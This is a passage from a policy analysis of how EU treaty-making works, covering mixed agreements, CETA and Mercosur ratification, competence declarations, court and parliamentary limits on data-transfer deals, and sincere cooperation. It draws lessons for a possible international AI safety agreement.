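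Wallonia got a joint statement from Canada, the Union and its members on how to interpret the treaty, but no change to the text. Belgium also promised to ask the Court of Justice whether the tribunal was compatible with Union law, and the Court found in April 2019 that it was. Several Belgian regional governments declared that they did not intend to ratify CETA with the tribunal in its existing form. Wallonia, which has under 1% of the Union's population, had delayed the signing by only three days, but it kept its veto over ratification.

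CETA has applied provisionally since 21 September 2017. The deal removes duties on 99% of tariff lines, and nearly all of those duties ended that day, according to the European Commission's *EU-Canada Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) and Digital Trade Agreement*. The investment protection framework and the tribunal are among the parts that still do not apply, according to HillNotes' *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2025), from Canada's parliamentary library.

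Ratification began quickly and then almost stopped. According to HillNotes, seven current member states ratified in 2017, eight more by the end of 2020, and only the Netherlands and Germany in the next three years. Nine states had still not ratified when Hungary's new government put a ratification bill to its parliament on 30 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada* (2026). They were Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Ireland expected to finish soon.

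An agreement can continue to apply provisionally after a member state's parliament rejects it. This happened with CETA, which the Cypriot parliament rejected in 2020. The Council had declared in 2016 that it would end provisional application only if a ratification failed "permanently and definitively" and the government concerned formally notified it. Cyprus sent no such notification. Hurrelmann (2023), a political scientist at Carleton University, could not rule out that CETA would never fully enter into force.

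Canada has most of the trade it bargained for, but the unfinished part of the deal causes problems for investors. Crina Viju-Miljusevic, a professor at the same university, told the Canadian Senate in November 2026 that investors faced different arrangements from one member state to the next, a particular problem for mining projects that need a lot of capital over many years. Canada also has difficulty getting Brussels to press for ratification. The Canadian Press' *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026) reports that Canada's ambassador to the Union said Brussels had removed language about ratification from the joint statement of that autumn's summit in Montreal.

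Provisional application would probably do less for an AI safety agreement than it did for trade, where tariff cuts could start early because tariffs are a Union matter. If an AI treaty combined rules for companies with duties on intelligence services, the Union could apply the company rules early, but the security duties would have to wait for national parliaments to approve them. A partner that had accepted the company rules in order to get the security duties might wait a decade for them.

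### Cutting the content to fit the procedure

The Singapore and Canada agreements led governments and the Commission to reconsider how to structure trade deals. In the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on the negotiation and conclusion of EU trade agreements* (2018), ministers noted the Commission's plan to negotiate trade deals that the Union could conclude alone and to put investment into separate mixed agreements. They reserved the right to decide on each split. The Commission had not asked for a mandate on investment protection for Australia and New Zealand, and ministers insisted that this should set no precedent. One possible reason for the omission was fear of national vetoes, and another was that New Zealand's government opposed investor tribunals at the time.

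The ministers also warned that separate trade agreements should not weaken the Union's leverage for obtaining ambitious investment agreements. A country that already has access to the European market has less reason to make concessions on investment. An AI agreement split into a commercial treaty and a later security protocol would have the same weakness, which could hurt whichever side cared more about the protocol.

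The same conclusions provided that the agreements then under negotiation with Mexico, Chile and the South American trade bloc Mercosur would "remain mixed". But in September 2025 the Commission presented the Mercosur deal as two texts. The partnership agreement covers everything and needs ratification by all 27 member states. The interim trade agreement has essentially the same trade obligations and needs only Parliament's consent and a qualified majority in the Council. It will lapse when the partnership agreement enters into force, but national parliaments are not obliged to ratify that agreement.

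The European Parliament's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026) argues that the split circumvents national parliaments and may depart from the 1999 negotiating directives, which authorised an association agreement. Parliament adopted the resolution by 334 votes to 324, with 11 abstentions, according to its *EU-Mercosur*. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court* notes that some members supported the referral as a legal precaution, so the vote does not necessarily show a majority against the deal itself.

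The interim agreement has nevertheless applied provisionally since 1 May 2026. Poland asked the Court to annul the Council's decision and to suspend it in the meantime, arguing among other things that the institutions had breached their duty of sincere cooperation. The Court's Vice-President dismissed the request for suspension on 29 September because Poland had not shown that it faced serious and irreparable damage, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application to suspend* (2026). That order did not decide whether the split was lawful.

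Given these cases, negotiators of an AI agreement will probably try to leave out anything that would trigger national ratification, or move it to a separate text. Splitting an agreement makes sense when the two parts work independently, as tariffs and investment tribunals do. It is riskier when one side accepts the first part only because of the second. A partner in that position could ask for a clause that suspends the first treaty if the second has not entered into force by a certain date.

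### Regional organisation clauses

Many treaties are open only to states, so a bloc needs a clause that admits it. Article 38 of the rail convention allows regional economic integration organisations to join if they can pass binding laws on the convention's subjects. The Union joined under this article, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 16 June 2011 on the signing and conclusion* (2013) records. The bloc may cast as many votes as it has members in the rail organisation, but if the bloc votes on a matter, those members may not.

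The Framework Convention is narrower about which blocs can join. Its text, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025), is open for signature by Council of Europe members, the other states that took part in the negotiations, and "the European Union". Article 31, which covers joining later, mentions only states. If the African Union or another bloc gained the power to make AI law for its members, the parties would have to amend the Convention to let it in.

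A partner gains a counterpart that can change the law across the whole bloc, but it may face one delegation with 27 votes, and it loses the chance to win over a few governments separately. If an agreement admits blocs in general instead of naming one, the parties also have to decide which organisations have enough power over their members to keep their promises.

Some states divide powers internally in a similar way. Under Article 33 of the Framework Convention, a federal state may make a reservation that limits its obligations to fit the powers of its central government, which must then encourage the constituent states to act. Only states may make this reservation, so it is open to the United States, whose states pass many of the country's AI laws, but not to the Union.

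### Declarations of competence

When a bloc and its members are both parties to an agreement, a declaration of competence is supposed to show other countries whether the bloc or its members control each subject. Niedźwiedź summarises the declaration the Union made when it joined the rail convention. The Union claimed exclusive competence wherever the convention might affect its own rules, and shared competence where Union rules existed but the convention did not affect them. An appendix listed the relevant Union laws.

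The declaration gives a partner a list of laws to read, but the partner still has to work out what the convention might "affect", a question that the Union's own institutions keep taking to court. The declaration also described Union competence as subject to "continuous development", and the Union reserved the right to exercise new powers without first updating the declaration. A single new AI regulation can move competence over a subject from the member states to the Union, so a declaration covering AI could be out of date within a year.

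The rail organisation has a better practical solution. Before each meeting, the Union tells it whether the Union or the member states will vote on each agenda item. This is more useful to a partner than a general declaration because the information is specific and arrives when the partner needs it.

However, it depends on the member states' cooperation. At the meeting in June 2014, Germany voted against the Union's position on some of the changes and disputed the Union's right to vote on them. *Commission v Germany* (2019), an advocate general's opinion at the Court of Justice of the European Union, deals with the lawsuit that followed, which Germany lost. The European Commission complained that Germany had weakened the Union's position with its international partners. Those partners had just seen Germany and the Union disagree in public about which of them was entitled to speak.

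### Joint fulfilment

Article 4 of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let a group of countries meet their emissions targets together. The countries had to notify the treaty's secretariat of each member's share when they ratified, and they could not change the shares during the commitment period. The European Union's members relied on this clause when they divided their joint emissions cut in 1998.

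Under the clause, nobody is in breach as long as the group meets its total, even a country that has exceeded its own share. If the group misses its total, each member is responsible for its own share, together with the Union.

Suppose two members have shares of 60 and 40, a total of 100. If they emit 70 and 30, both comply, because the group has kept to 100. If they emit 70 and 35, the group exceeds its total by five. The first member is then in breach because it exceeded its share by ten, and the Union shares responsibility for the breach. The second member is not in breach because it stayed within its share.

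A partner gains a guaranteed total for the group and knows in advance whom to blame if the group misses it. But it gives up any say in how the group divides the effort, and has no grounds to object if one member's emissions rise while its neighbours' fall.

This device suits duties whose amounts governments can add together, such as a limit on the total computing power in certain facilities across a group of countries. It would not suit a duty to test every powerful model before release, because extra tests in Spain do not make an untested model in Ireland safer.

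### Disconnection clauses

A disconnection clause lets the Union's members apply Union law among themselves in place of the treaty. The Framework Convention has one in Article 27(2). Parties that are members of the Union "shall, in their mutual relations, apply European Union rules" on matters the Convention covers. They must respect the Convention's object and purpose, and the Convention still applies in full between them and other parties.

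For now the clause has little effect, because the Union joined without its member states. It would become important if they joined later. A second sentence extends it to other parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". This probably refers to countries such as Norway, which adopt much of the Union's single-market law without being members.

The clause assures the Union that the treaty will not disturb its internal market, and the Union might not take part without that assurance. Partners gain its participation but have less influence over what happens inside the bloc. If the Union weakened the AI Act and Canada objected about dealings between France and Germany, Canada would have to show a conflict with the Convention's object and purpose, which is harder to prove than the breach of a specific duty.

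Disconnection is also easier to apply to some treaties than to others. Extraditing a suspect from France to Germany is clearly a relation between two states. The Framework Convention mostly concerns what a government owes to people affected by AI in its own territory, and it is much less clear which of those duties belong to the members' "mutual relations".

### Members that join in the Union's interest

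Sometimes the Union has the power to make a treaty, but only states can join it. An example is the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime. The Protocol helps investigators obtain electronic evidence from other countries. It is open only to parties to the Budapest Convention, which the Union cannot join. In April 2022 the Council of the EU therefore authorised the member states to sign the Protocol "in the interest of the European Union", and in February 2023 it authorised them to ratify it.

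The members sign as states, but the authorisation came with common EU instructions on which reservations and declarations to make. For example, they have to declare that if a foreign order for subscriber data is sent directly to a company on their territory, a prosecutor, a judicial authority or another independent body must issue or supervise it.

Partners do not have to reopen an old treaty to admit a bloc, and each member is directly answerable to them. But they have to wait for each member to ratify separately, and a national government, such as Portugal's or Finland's, may be unable to change a declaration even if it wants to. This arrangement could be the quickest option if an AI agreement grows out of an existing organisation that admits only states.

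The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime admits blocs from the start. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and the Union and a number of its members signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. A regional economic integration organisation may sign if at least one of its members has signed, and may ratify if at least one has ratified. It must declare the extent of its competence and report relevant changes. The Convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and a bloc's ratification does not count in addition to those of its members.

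A partner is therefore sure to have at least one member state bound alongside the Union. Unlike under the Budapest protocol, the Union itself is also a party. But the partner may have to deal with a Union that has ratified the agreement, some member states that have and others that have not, each responsible for a different part of the text.

### Who answers for a breach

Suppose a mixed AI agreement requires every party to report serious incidents, and an incident in a laboratory in one member state goes unreported. The national regulator and the Commission's AI Office each believe the other was responsible for reporting it. The injured partner has no access to their files and may not know whom to pursue.

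| Form of participation | Whom a partner can hold responsible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Union alone | The Union | Its members have to comply under Union law, but the partner has no claim against them under the treaty |
| Mixed, without a division of duties | Generally the Union and the members together | Each may point to the other |
| Mixed, with a declaration of competence | Depends on the treaty, often whoever has competence | Competence may have moved since the declaration |
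| Joint fulfilment under Kyoto | Each member for its own share, with the Union | Only applies once the group has missed its total |
| Members in the Union's interest | The member state | The Union may have dictated the conduct in dispute |

Annex IX of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, to which the Union and its members are parties, lets any state party ask an international organisation or its member states which of them is responsible for a specific matter. If they fail to answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they are jointly and severally liable, so the state may hold any one of them responsible for the whole breach.

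An AI agreement could adopt that rule with a fixed deadline, perhaps 30 days. The Union could then join without first settling its internal disputes, and a partner would no longer lose out when the Union and its members could not agree on an answer.

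## How data-transfer agreements met limits set by courts and parliaments

A clause that a government has agreed with the Commission may still fail, even if it falls within the Union's powers and the Council's mandate. The Court of Justice may find that it violates the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Union's bill of rights, or the European Parliament may refuse its consent. Both possibilities limit what the Union's negotiator can promise. Ministers can rewrite the mandate but cannot overrule the Court, so after such a finding either the negotiators have to change the clause or all the member states have to revise the founding treaties. Parliament's refusal is less final, since its members may accept a better text.

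Agreements on sending personal data abroad have run into these limits most often. Between 2006 and 2020, the Court and Parliament stopped five such arrangements, four of them with the United States.

### Passenger data: Parliament wins in court and gets a worse text

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines to give its customs agency electronic access to their reservation records, known as passenger name records (PNR). These can include payment details, email addresses and meal preferences. Airlines that refused risked fines and losing their landing rights, but complying could break the European Union's Data Protection Directive, which generally allowed transfers only to countries with "adequate" protection.

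In May 2004 the Union tried to solve the problem with two acts. The Commission adopted an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the American agency would protect the records well enough. The Council then concluded an agreement that gave the agency access to the airlines' systems. Parliament had asked the Court in April for an opinion on the draft agreement, but the Council did not wait for its answer. Parliament withdrew its request and sued to annul both acts.

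Parliament won on 30 May 2006, but only on the question of legal powers. The directive did not cover data processing for public security or criminal law. The European Court of Justice's *The Court annuls the Council decision concerning the conclusion of an agreement* (2006) explains that airlines had collected the data to sell tickets, but the transfer was for fighting terrorism and serious crime. The Commission therefore could not use the directive, and the Council could not use the single-market power that is now Article 114. The judges did not examine whether the agreement violated anyone's privacy. Advocate General Philippe Léger had done so and would have rejected Parliament's privacy arguments.

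The Court kept the adequacy decision in effect until 30 September 2006, partly because the agreement bound the Union for 90 days after notice of termination. The negotiators missed that date, and for about 18 days airlines had no legal basis for the transfers.

Mendez (2007) called Parliament's victory "Pyrrhic" in *Passenger Name Record Agreement*. The replacement agreement rested on the Union's powers over police cooperation, where Parliament then had hardly any role. It gave more of the US Department of Homeland Security access to the passenger records. In an accompanying letter, the department loosened its earlier promises on sharing data and left open whether it would ever destroy the data. Only one of the members who spoke in Parliament's debate defended the deal, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on European Union Twenty-First Report*.

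A longer-term agreement followed in 2007. It listed 19 types of data instead of 34, as the legal news service Out-Law reported, but it extended storage from three and a half years to 15. Parliament complained that the safeguards were non-binding assurances, which the department could change on its own, according to a summary on Parltrack, a database of parliamentary procedures.

Mendez suggests that the text got worse because the Union's negotiators could no longer cite the directive after the Court ruled that it did not apply. The United States had made concessions in 2004 because both sides assumed that it did.

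By the next agreement, in 2012, Parliament had the power to refuse consent. According to EUbusiness, the new text moved the safeguards out of a side letter and cut storage to ten years for serious crime, but kept it at 15 years for terrorism. Parliament approved the agreement by 409 votes to 226, with 33 abstentions, and rejected a proposal to ask the Court for an opinion first, according to WiredGov's *Parliament gives green light to air passenger data deal with the US*. Sophie in 't Veld, who had led Parliament's work on the file, withdrew her name from the report.

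### SWIFT: Parliament uses its veto

SWIFT is a Belgian company whose network carries payment messages between banks. After 2001 the US Treasury searched these messages for signs of terrorist financing, using copies that SWIFT kept in the United States. At the end of 2009 SWIFT began storing European messages only in Europe, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the European Union.

The Council approved an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave Parliament a veto. According to Greens/EFA (2010), the Green group in Parliament, it applied from 1 February 2010, before Parliament had voted. Finextra's *Parliament votes to scrap EU-US Swift data transfer deal* reports that Adam Szubin, the Treasury official in charge of the programme, warned of security gaps and serious diplomatic consequences if Parliament rejected the agreement.

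Parliament rejected the SWIFT agreement with the USA on 11 February, by 378 votes to 196 with 31 abstentions. The press release in Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA* lists Parliament's concerns as privacy, proportionality and reciprocity. A motion to postpone the vote had failed by only 15 votes, so the outcome was less certain than the final margin suggests. Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, who led Parliament's work on the agreement, said the Council had not been tough enough on data protection, according to Out-Law.

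The members also objected to how the Council had treated them. The Greens complained that it had "sidelined" Parliament and warned that Parliament would not accept being a junior partner. The United States was therefore partly caught in a dispute between the Union's institutions.

Negotiators agreed on a new text on 28 June, and Parliament approved it on 8 July by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement* (2010) records. The new text added two main checks. Europol, the Union's police agency, would examine American requests before SWIFT sent any data. An EU official in the United States would monitor the searches and could block them, according to MaltaToday's *EP clears way for reworked SWIFT deal* (2010).

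International Law Observer's *European Parliament approves SWIFT Agreement* (2010) notes that the agreement still allowed mass transfers, though not of data on payments between member states. Europol was also an odd choice of supervisor, since a police agency has an interest in the leads the searches produce.

### Canada: the Court examines a draft

Under Article 218(11) TFEU, Parliament can also ask the Court for an opinion on a treaty before the Union is bound by it. The opinion can cover the treaty's content as well as the Union's power to conclude it.

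The Union and Canada signed a passenger data agreement in June 2014. When the Council asked for consent, Parliament voted 383 to 271 to refer the text to the Court, according to PILA's *CJEU finds data transfer agreement between Canada and the EU incompatible* (2017). In Opinion 1/15, issued on 26 July 2017, the Court tested a draft international agreement against the Charter for the first time and found that the Union could not conclude it in its current form.

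The judges accepted the transfer of every passenger's data because automated checks before arrival could identify risky travellers whom the authorities did not yet know. But the agreement would have let Canada keep all passengers' records for up to five years, including those of travellers who had left the country without raising suspicion. The judges saw no connection, even an indirect one, between those travellers' records and the fight against terrorism.

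The table compares the Court's main demands with the replacement agreement that Canada and the European Union signed in October 2024. The demands are given in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court declares that the agreement envisaged between the European Union and* (2017), and the new text is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on the transfer and processing* (2025).

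| Subject | Court's demand in 2017 | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data, such as religion or health | No transfer without a particularly solid justification, which the draft lacked | Canada may not process such data and must delete any it receives |
| Use after the passenger has entered Canada | New circumstances, and normally prior review by a court or independent body | The same, with exceptions for urgency and for developing or checking the screening models |
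| Storage after departure | Only with objective evidence that the passenger may present a risk | Only where Canada sees a connection with terrorism or serious crime, based on objective elements |
| Disclosure to other countries | Only with an equivalent EU agreement or an adequacy decision | The same, except for serious and imminent threats, where a written assurance is enough |
| Telling passengers | Individual notice of use or disclosure | Written notice, with reasonable efforts, once it no longer endangers an investigation |
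| Oversight | An independent supervisory authority | One or more independent authorities with powers to investigate |

The replacement follows the opinion closely but not completely. It includes an exception, absent from the Court's list, for sharing data with other countries on a written assurance, and it lets Canada itself decide whether there is a reason to keep a passenger's record after they leave. The European Data Protection Supervisor nevertheless found the necessary safeguards in the text, according to eucrim's *PNR Agreement with Canada Signed*. Parliament consented in March 2025 by 521 votes to 90, with 45 abstentions, and the Council concluded the agreement on 14 April, according to Wahl's *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement* (2025). In April 2026 the Union's legal database still did not list the agreement as in force.

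After the 2017 opinion, in 't Veld said that similar arrangements with the United States on passenger and bank data could now face legal challenges (Corder 2017, *EU court*). But the Court can act only if someone brings a case. The Court objected to Canada storing unsuspected travellers' data for five years, whereas the 2012 agreement allowed the United States to store data for up to 15 years. Parliament had chosen not to ask the Court about the 2012 agreement.

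### Schrems I, Schrems II and Latombe

Most data that crosses the Atlantic travels between companies. A company may send personal data to a country for which the Commission has adopted an adequacy decision. The Court requires that country's protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the Union's, though not identical.

The Court has annulled two such decisions for the United States, both after complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. Schrems objected to Facebook sending European users' data to a country where intelligence agencies could access it. In October 2015, the Court's *Schrems I* ruling struck down Safe Harbor, under which American companies certified that they followed privacy principles. American law let the authorities override those principles for national security and gave Europeans no effective legal remedy.

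The replacement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. In *Schrems II* (July 2020), the Court also annulled the decision approving Privacy Shield. It found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarises the grounds in both cases as privacy and redress.

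For the third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, President Biden ordered that surveillance be necessary and proportionate, and the US government set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The French politician Philippe Latombe asked the Union's General Court to annul the Commission's decision approving the framework. Latombe sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity, according to Allioui's *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

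The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found the American review court sufficiently independent. It also ruled that intelligence agencies did not need prior authorisation to collect data in bulk, provided that a court could review the collection afterwards. The judges assessed the framework as it stood when the Commission adopted it in 2023, so they did not consider later changes in the United States.

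Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (case C-703/25 P), and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. More than 3,700 organisations were then taking part in the Data Privacy Framework. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

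One such shift came in 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the European Commission's decision refers to the FTC's independence. Schrems's organisation, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the ruling has major implications for transfers. In July, the board of Europe's data protection authorities asked the European Commission for a review. A Commission official replied that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The distinction is fair, but European law requires independent supervision on the commercial side too.

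The pending appeal may not settle this point, because appeals are limited to questions of law and the General Court considered only the situation in 2023. In August 2026, Schrems was drafting a separate challenge that would raise it directly.

### Why it matters whether the promise is in a treaty

The Data Privacy Framework is, for the Union, a unilateral decision by the Commission, although it is often called an agreement. The United States changed its own rules, and the Commission then found them adequate.

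| | Treaty | Adequacy decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts it for the Union | The Council | The Commission, after a committee of member states' officials votes |
| Parliament's power | Veto in many fields | Non-binding resolution |
| Court opinion in advance | Available | Not available |
| Duty owed to the partner | Binding under international law | None |
| How the Union can withdraw | As the treaty provides, with 120 days' notice in the Canadian text | The Commission suspends or repeals it |

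An adequacy decision is easier to obtain than an agreement like the one on SWIFT, which ended when Parliament voted against it. In May 2023 Parliament opposed the draft decision for the new framework by 306 votes to 27, with 231 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not support adequacy decision authorising transfer of personal data*. The Commission still adopted the decision two months later.

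But an adequacy decision is also easier to lose. A single user's complaint to a national authority can reach the Court years after companies have begun to depend on the decision. In 2006 the Court allowed four months for a replacement, partly because a treaty still bound the Union. In *Schrems II* it gave no grace period, and transfers that relied on Privacy Shield lost their legal basis that day. Companies could still use other tools, such as standard contract clauses, though these require safeguards of their own. When someone challenges the decision, the American government can do little beyond taking part in the case, as it has in Latombe's.

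A partner can ask for the adequacy finding to be written into the treaty itself. Article 5 of the new Canadian agreement, for example, deems Canada's handling of passenger data adequate as long as Canada complies with the agreement. The Commission cannot withdraw that finding on its own. Under the 2004 agreement with the United States, by contrast, American access lasted only as long as the separate adequacy decision applied.

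The nearest AI equivalent to an adequacy decision would be a Commission finding that another country's safety rules for AI models are as good as the Union's. Companies from that country would gain easier access to the European market without a treaty, but their government would have no guarantee that the arrangement would last.

### Do the ceilings weaken the Union?

The case against the Union as a partner is that a government can make concessions to the Commission, perhaps politically difficult ones, and then have a court or parliament that took no part in the talks cancel what it got in return. After that happens a few times, the government may offer less or turn to individual member states. The Union's unfinished talks with the United States on electronic evidence involve similar privacy questions, and the American negotiators know what happened to the earlier deals.

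Putnam pointed out that a veto at home can strengthen a negotiator's position. In *The role of the European Parliament in international negotiations after Lisbon*, Ripoll Servent (2014) uses this idea to analyse the SWIFT case, the first negotiation under the new consent procedure. In *The role of the European Parliament in the conclusion of the Transatlantic*, Santos Vara (2013) finds that Parliament's new powers allowed it to influence agreements on personal data.

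The SWIFT case mostly supports the reply. The United States had warned of serious consequences, but within five months it had resumed negotiations and accepted more European supervision. It had a strong reason to, because the data it wanted were now in Europe. Parliament's demands were also modest enough to meet, since the bulk transfers continued. A refusal would probably have achieved less if the Treasury could have obtained the data elsewhere, or if Parliament had insisted on ending bulk transfers.

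Both sides have a point in the Canadian case. The text improved on nearly every subject the Court had listed, and the opinion gave the Union's negotiators specific demands they could not trade away. But Canada waited more than seven years after the opinion for a new agreement to be signed. The delay was also bad for passengers. The new agreement covers data that Canada received before the agreement entered into force, which suggests that transfers continued in the meantime without the new safeguards.

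A legal limit can also leave the Union with a worse text, as happened after the 2006 judgment. The Court ruled only on the Union's powers and set no requirements for the content, so the United States could reopen the whole agreement. The Court's opinion on the agreement with Canada, by contrast, specified what a lawful text had to contain. A ruling therefore helps the Union's negotiators more if it deals with the substance and comes before the other side has signed.

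The second condition is hard to meet. The Court needs a fairly complete text before it can judge whether an agreement respects the Charter, and the partner cannot request an opinion itself. A request also does not stop the Council from acting, as Parliament learned in 2004. Parliament can now withhold consent while it waits, but the Council can still apply an agreement provisionally, as it did with Mercosur. A cautious partner could ask the Union to seek an opinion after negotiators agree on a text but before anyone signs it. That could delay the agreement by two or three years, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

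### What exposes an agreement to challenge

Bulk transfer attracts lawsuits but does not by itself make an agreement unlawful. The Court accepted that Canada could receive every passenger's data, and the General Court accepted bulk collection by American agencies. Rules on storage and later use are more vulnerable, because each use needs its own justification. If an AI agreement required companies to send users' conversations to a foreign agency that looks for attempts to build weapons, a short automated search would be easier to defend than keeping every conversation for five years. An agreement to share model test results would usually carry less legal risk, because those results need not contain personal data.

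Weak oversight was a problem in both the Canadian draft and Privacy Shield. Oversight also has to stay independent over time. Much of the oversight in the current framework rests on a presidential order and on agencies whose leadership a president can change, so an election can weaken the legal case for the framework. A partner that sets up its supervisor by statute gives the Union's courts less reason to doubt that the supervisor will remain independent.

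The lack of a remedy for individuals was central to both *Schrems* judgments. A complaints office was not enough, because it could not order an intelligence agency to do anything. If an AI agreement let a foreign government use European data to put people on a watch list, those people would need a body that could order the government to correct or erase their entries.

A court can strike down an agreement whose legal basis doesn't match its purpose, however strong its safeguards are. The Court found in Opinion 1/15 that the Canadian agreement needed two bases, data protection and police cooperation, because it pursued both aims equally. The Framework Convention rests on Article 114 alone, which suits a treaty that mainly sets rules for AI systems on the market. But if a later AI agreement used Article 114 to send companies' data to foreign security services, it would repeat the mistake of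 2004, even if the companies had collected the data for commercial reasons.

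## Speaking with one voice

Even when the courts and Parliament accept a deal, a member state can undermine it by publicly asking for something else. European politicians therefore often call on the Union to "speak with one voice". The phrase covers four arrangements, and a bloc can have some of them without the others.

### Position, speaker, party and vote

A bloc has one position when its members have agreed on what they want, and one speaker when a single person or institution presents that position. It is one party when the bloc joins the treaty but its members do not. It has one vote, loosely speaking, when it votes as a unit, even if the other parties let it cast as many votes as it has members.

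| Setting | Position | Speaker | Who joins | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting of the Framework Convention | Common on Union matters | Commission, on Union matters | Not yet relevant | 27 separate votes |
| Framework Convention once in force | Common | Commission | Union alone | The Union wants 27, cast together |
| Stockholm Convention on chemicals | Common, in principle | Union or member states | Union and its members | The Union casts its members' votes, or they cast their own |
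| United Nations (UN) General Assembly | Common where members agree | The Union's delegation and the governments | Members only, with the Union as an observer | 27 separate votes |

Meunier and Nicolaïdis (1999) observed that Europe formally negotiates on trade through the Commission, while in foreign policy its governments speak for themselves. An AI agreement can involve both fields, so a partner should ask about each arrangement separately. An agreed position gives a partner little assurance if the members can vote against it, and a partner cannot infer who will be responsible for a breach from the fact that the bloc has a single speaker.

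### Sweden's chemical proposal

Sincere cooperation, now in Article 4(3) TEU, is the duty of the Union and its member states to help each other carry out the tasks that flow from the founding treaties. It can stop a government from acting alone abroad even where the government has the power to act. The leading case concerns perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS), a toxic and long-lasting chemical once common in firefighting foam and stain-resistant coatings.

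The Stockholm Convention requires its parties to eliminate or restrict the chemicals listed in its annexes. Any party may propose adding a chemical. A committee of experts reviews the proposal, and the Conference of the Parties decides whether to list it.

In September 2004 Sweden asked the other European governments to propose PFOS jointly, and said it might do so alone. In March 2005 the Council recommended considering up to three more substances, giving priority to those already controlled under the Aarhus Protocol, which did not yet cover PFOS. On 6 July 2005 a Council working party recognised that PFOS had the characteristics of a persistent pollutant. It planned to propose PFOS under the Aarhus Protocol once the Commission had drafted European restrictions, but postponed the choice of substances for the Stockholm Convention. Eight days later Sweden proposed PFOS on its own.

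The Commission sued, and Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported Sweden. They argued that there was no common position on PFOS, so a state with shared competence was free to act. The Dutch government added that nobody could expect Sweden to wait indefinitely when the Commission and the member states all agreed the chemical was dangerous.

The Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled against Sweden in *Commission v Sweden* (2010), case C-246/07. It assumed that competence was shared and held that the duty still applied. A common position did not need any particular form, as long as the Commission could prove its content. The Council's conclusions and the working party's minutes were enough to show a "concerted common strategy" not to propose PFOS yet. One reason for that strategy was that new listings could lead developing countries to ask for more financial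 aid.

The Stockholm Convention's voting rule also counted against Sweden. The Union may cast as many votes as it has members that are parties, but only if none of those members votes separately. If Sweden had voted for its own proposal, the Union could not have voted, and the other members could have voted for or against it. If the Union had voted against the proposal, Sweden could not have defended it. In both cases, the listing might have bound the Union, which did not have enough votes to block it.

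The Court declared a breach and ordered Sweden to pay the Commission's costs. It rejected a second complaint, that Sweden had violated the procedure for making treaties, because that procedure does not cover proposals within an existing treaty. By then the parties to the Stockholm Convention had agreed, in May 2009, to restrict PFOS, which largely achieved Sweden's aim.

Delgado Casteleiro and Larik argue in *The Duty to Remain Silent* that in the case law the duty falls mainly on the member states, and requires them to refrain from acting rather than to make their best efforts. The United Kingdom had made a related objection in court, that the Commission's reading would give the Community exclusive competence in practice where it had none in law. The criticism fits this case well, since a postponed discussion was enough to bind Sweden. But the judgment rested on evidence of a strategy, so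 a government that raised a subject its partners had never discussed would have a better defence.

Suppose the Union and its members are all parties to an AI agreement with an annex listing dangerous model capabilities. Finnish researchers find a capability they think belongs on the list, but the Council has discussed it and decided to wait. Under the PFOS judgment, Finland would probably have to wait too, even if nobody disputed the danger. A partner that wants early warnings could ask for a separate right to circulate findings without proposing an amendment. The Court objected to Sweden's proposal mainly because it could lead to a rule binding the Union, which a technical report would not do.

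### When internal constraints help a negotiator

The PFOS judges assumed that disunity weakens the Union's negotiating power. *What Single Voice?* (Meunier, 2000) gives a more complicated account, based on trade talks with the United States. It argues that the Council's voting rule (unanimity or majority) and the freedom the Council gives the Commission affect the Union's bargaining power, measured by how little the other side gets, in ways that depend on which side wants the other to change its policy.

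| Rules in the Union | The partner wants Europe to change | Europe wants the partner to change |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity and a tightly controlled negotiator | The most reluctant member sets the result, and agreement is unlikely | One member can stop the demand, so talks may never begin |
| Majority and a freer negotiator | The decisive member sets the result, and agreement is more likely | Talks are more likely, but the partner still decides how far to move |

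So the same veto that makes the Union hard to push also makes it bad at pushing others for change. Meunier predicts that under unanimity the most reluctant member gets the treaty it likes best. This is a stronger prediction than that of the earlier toy example, in which a partner could push that member until it barely preferred a treaty to none.

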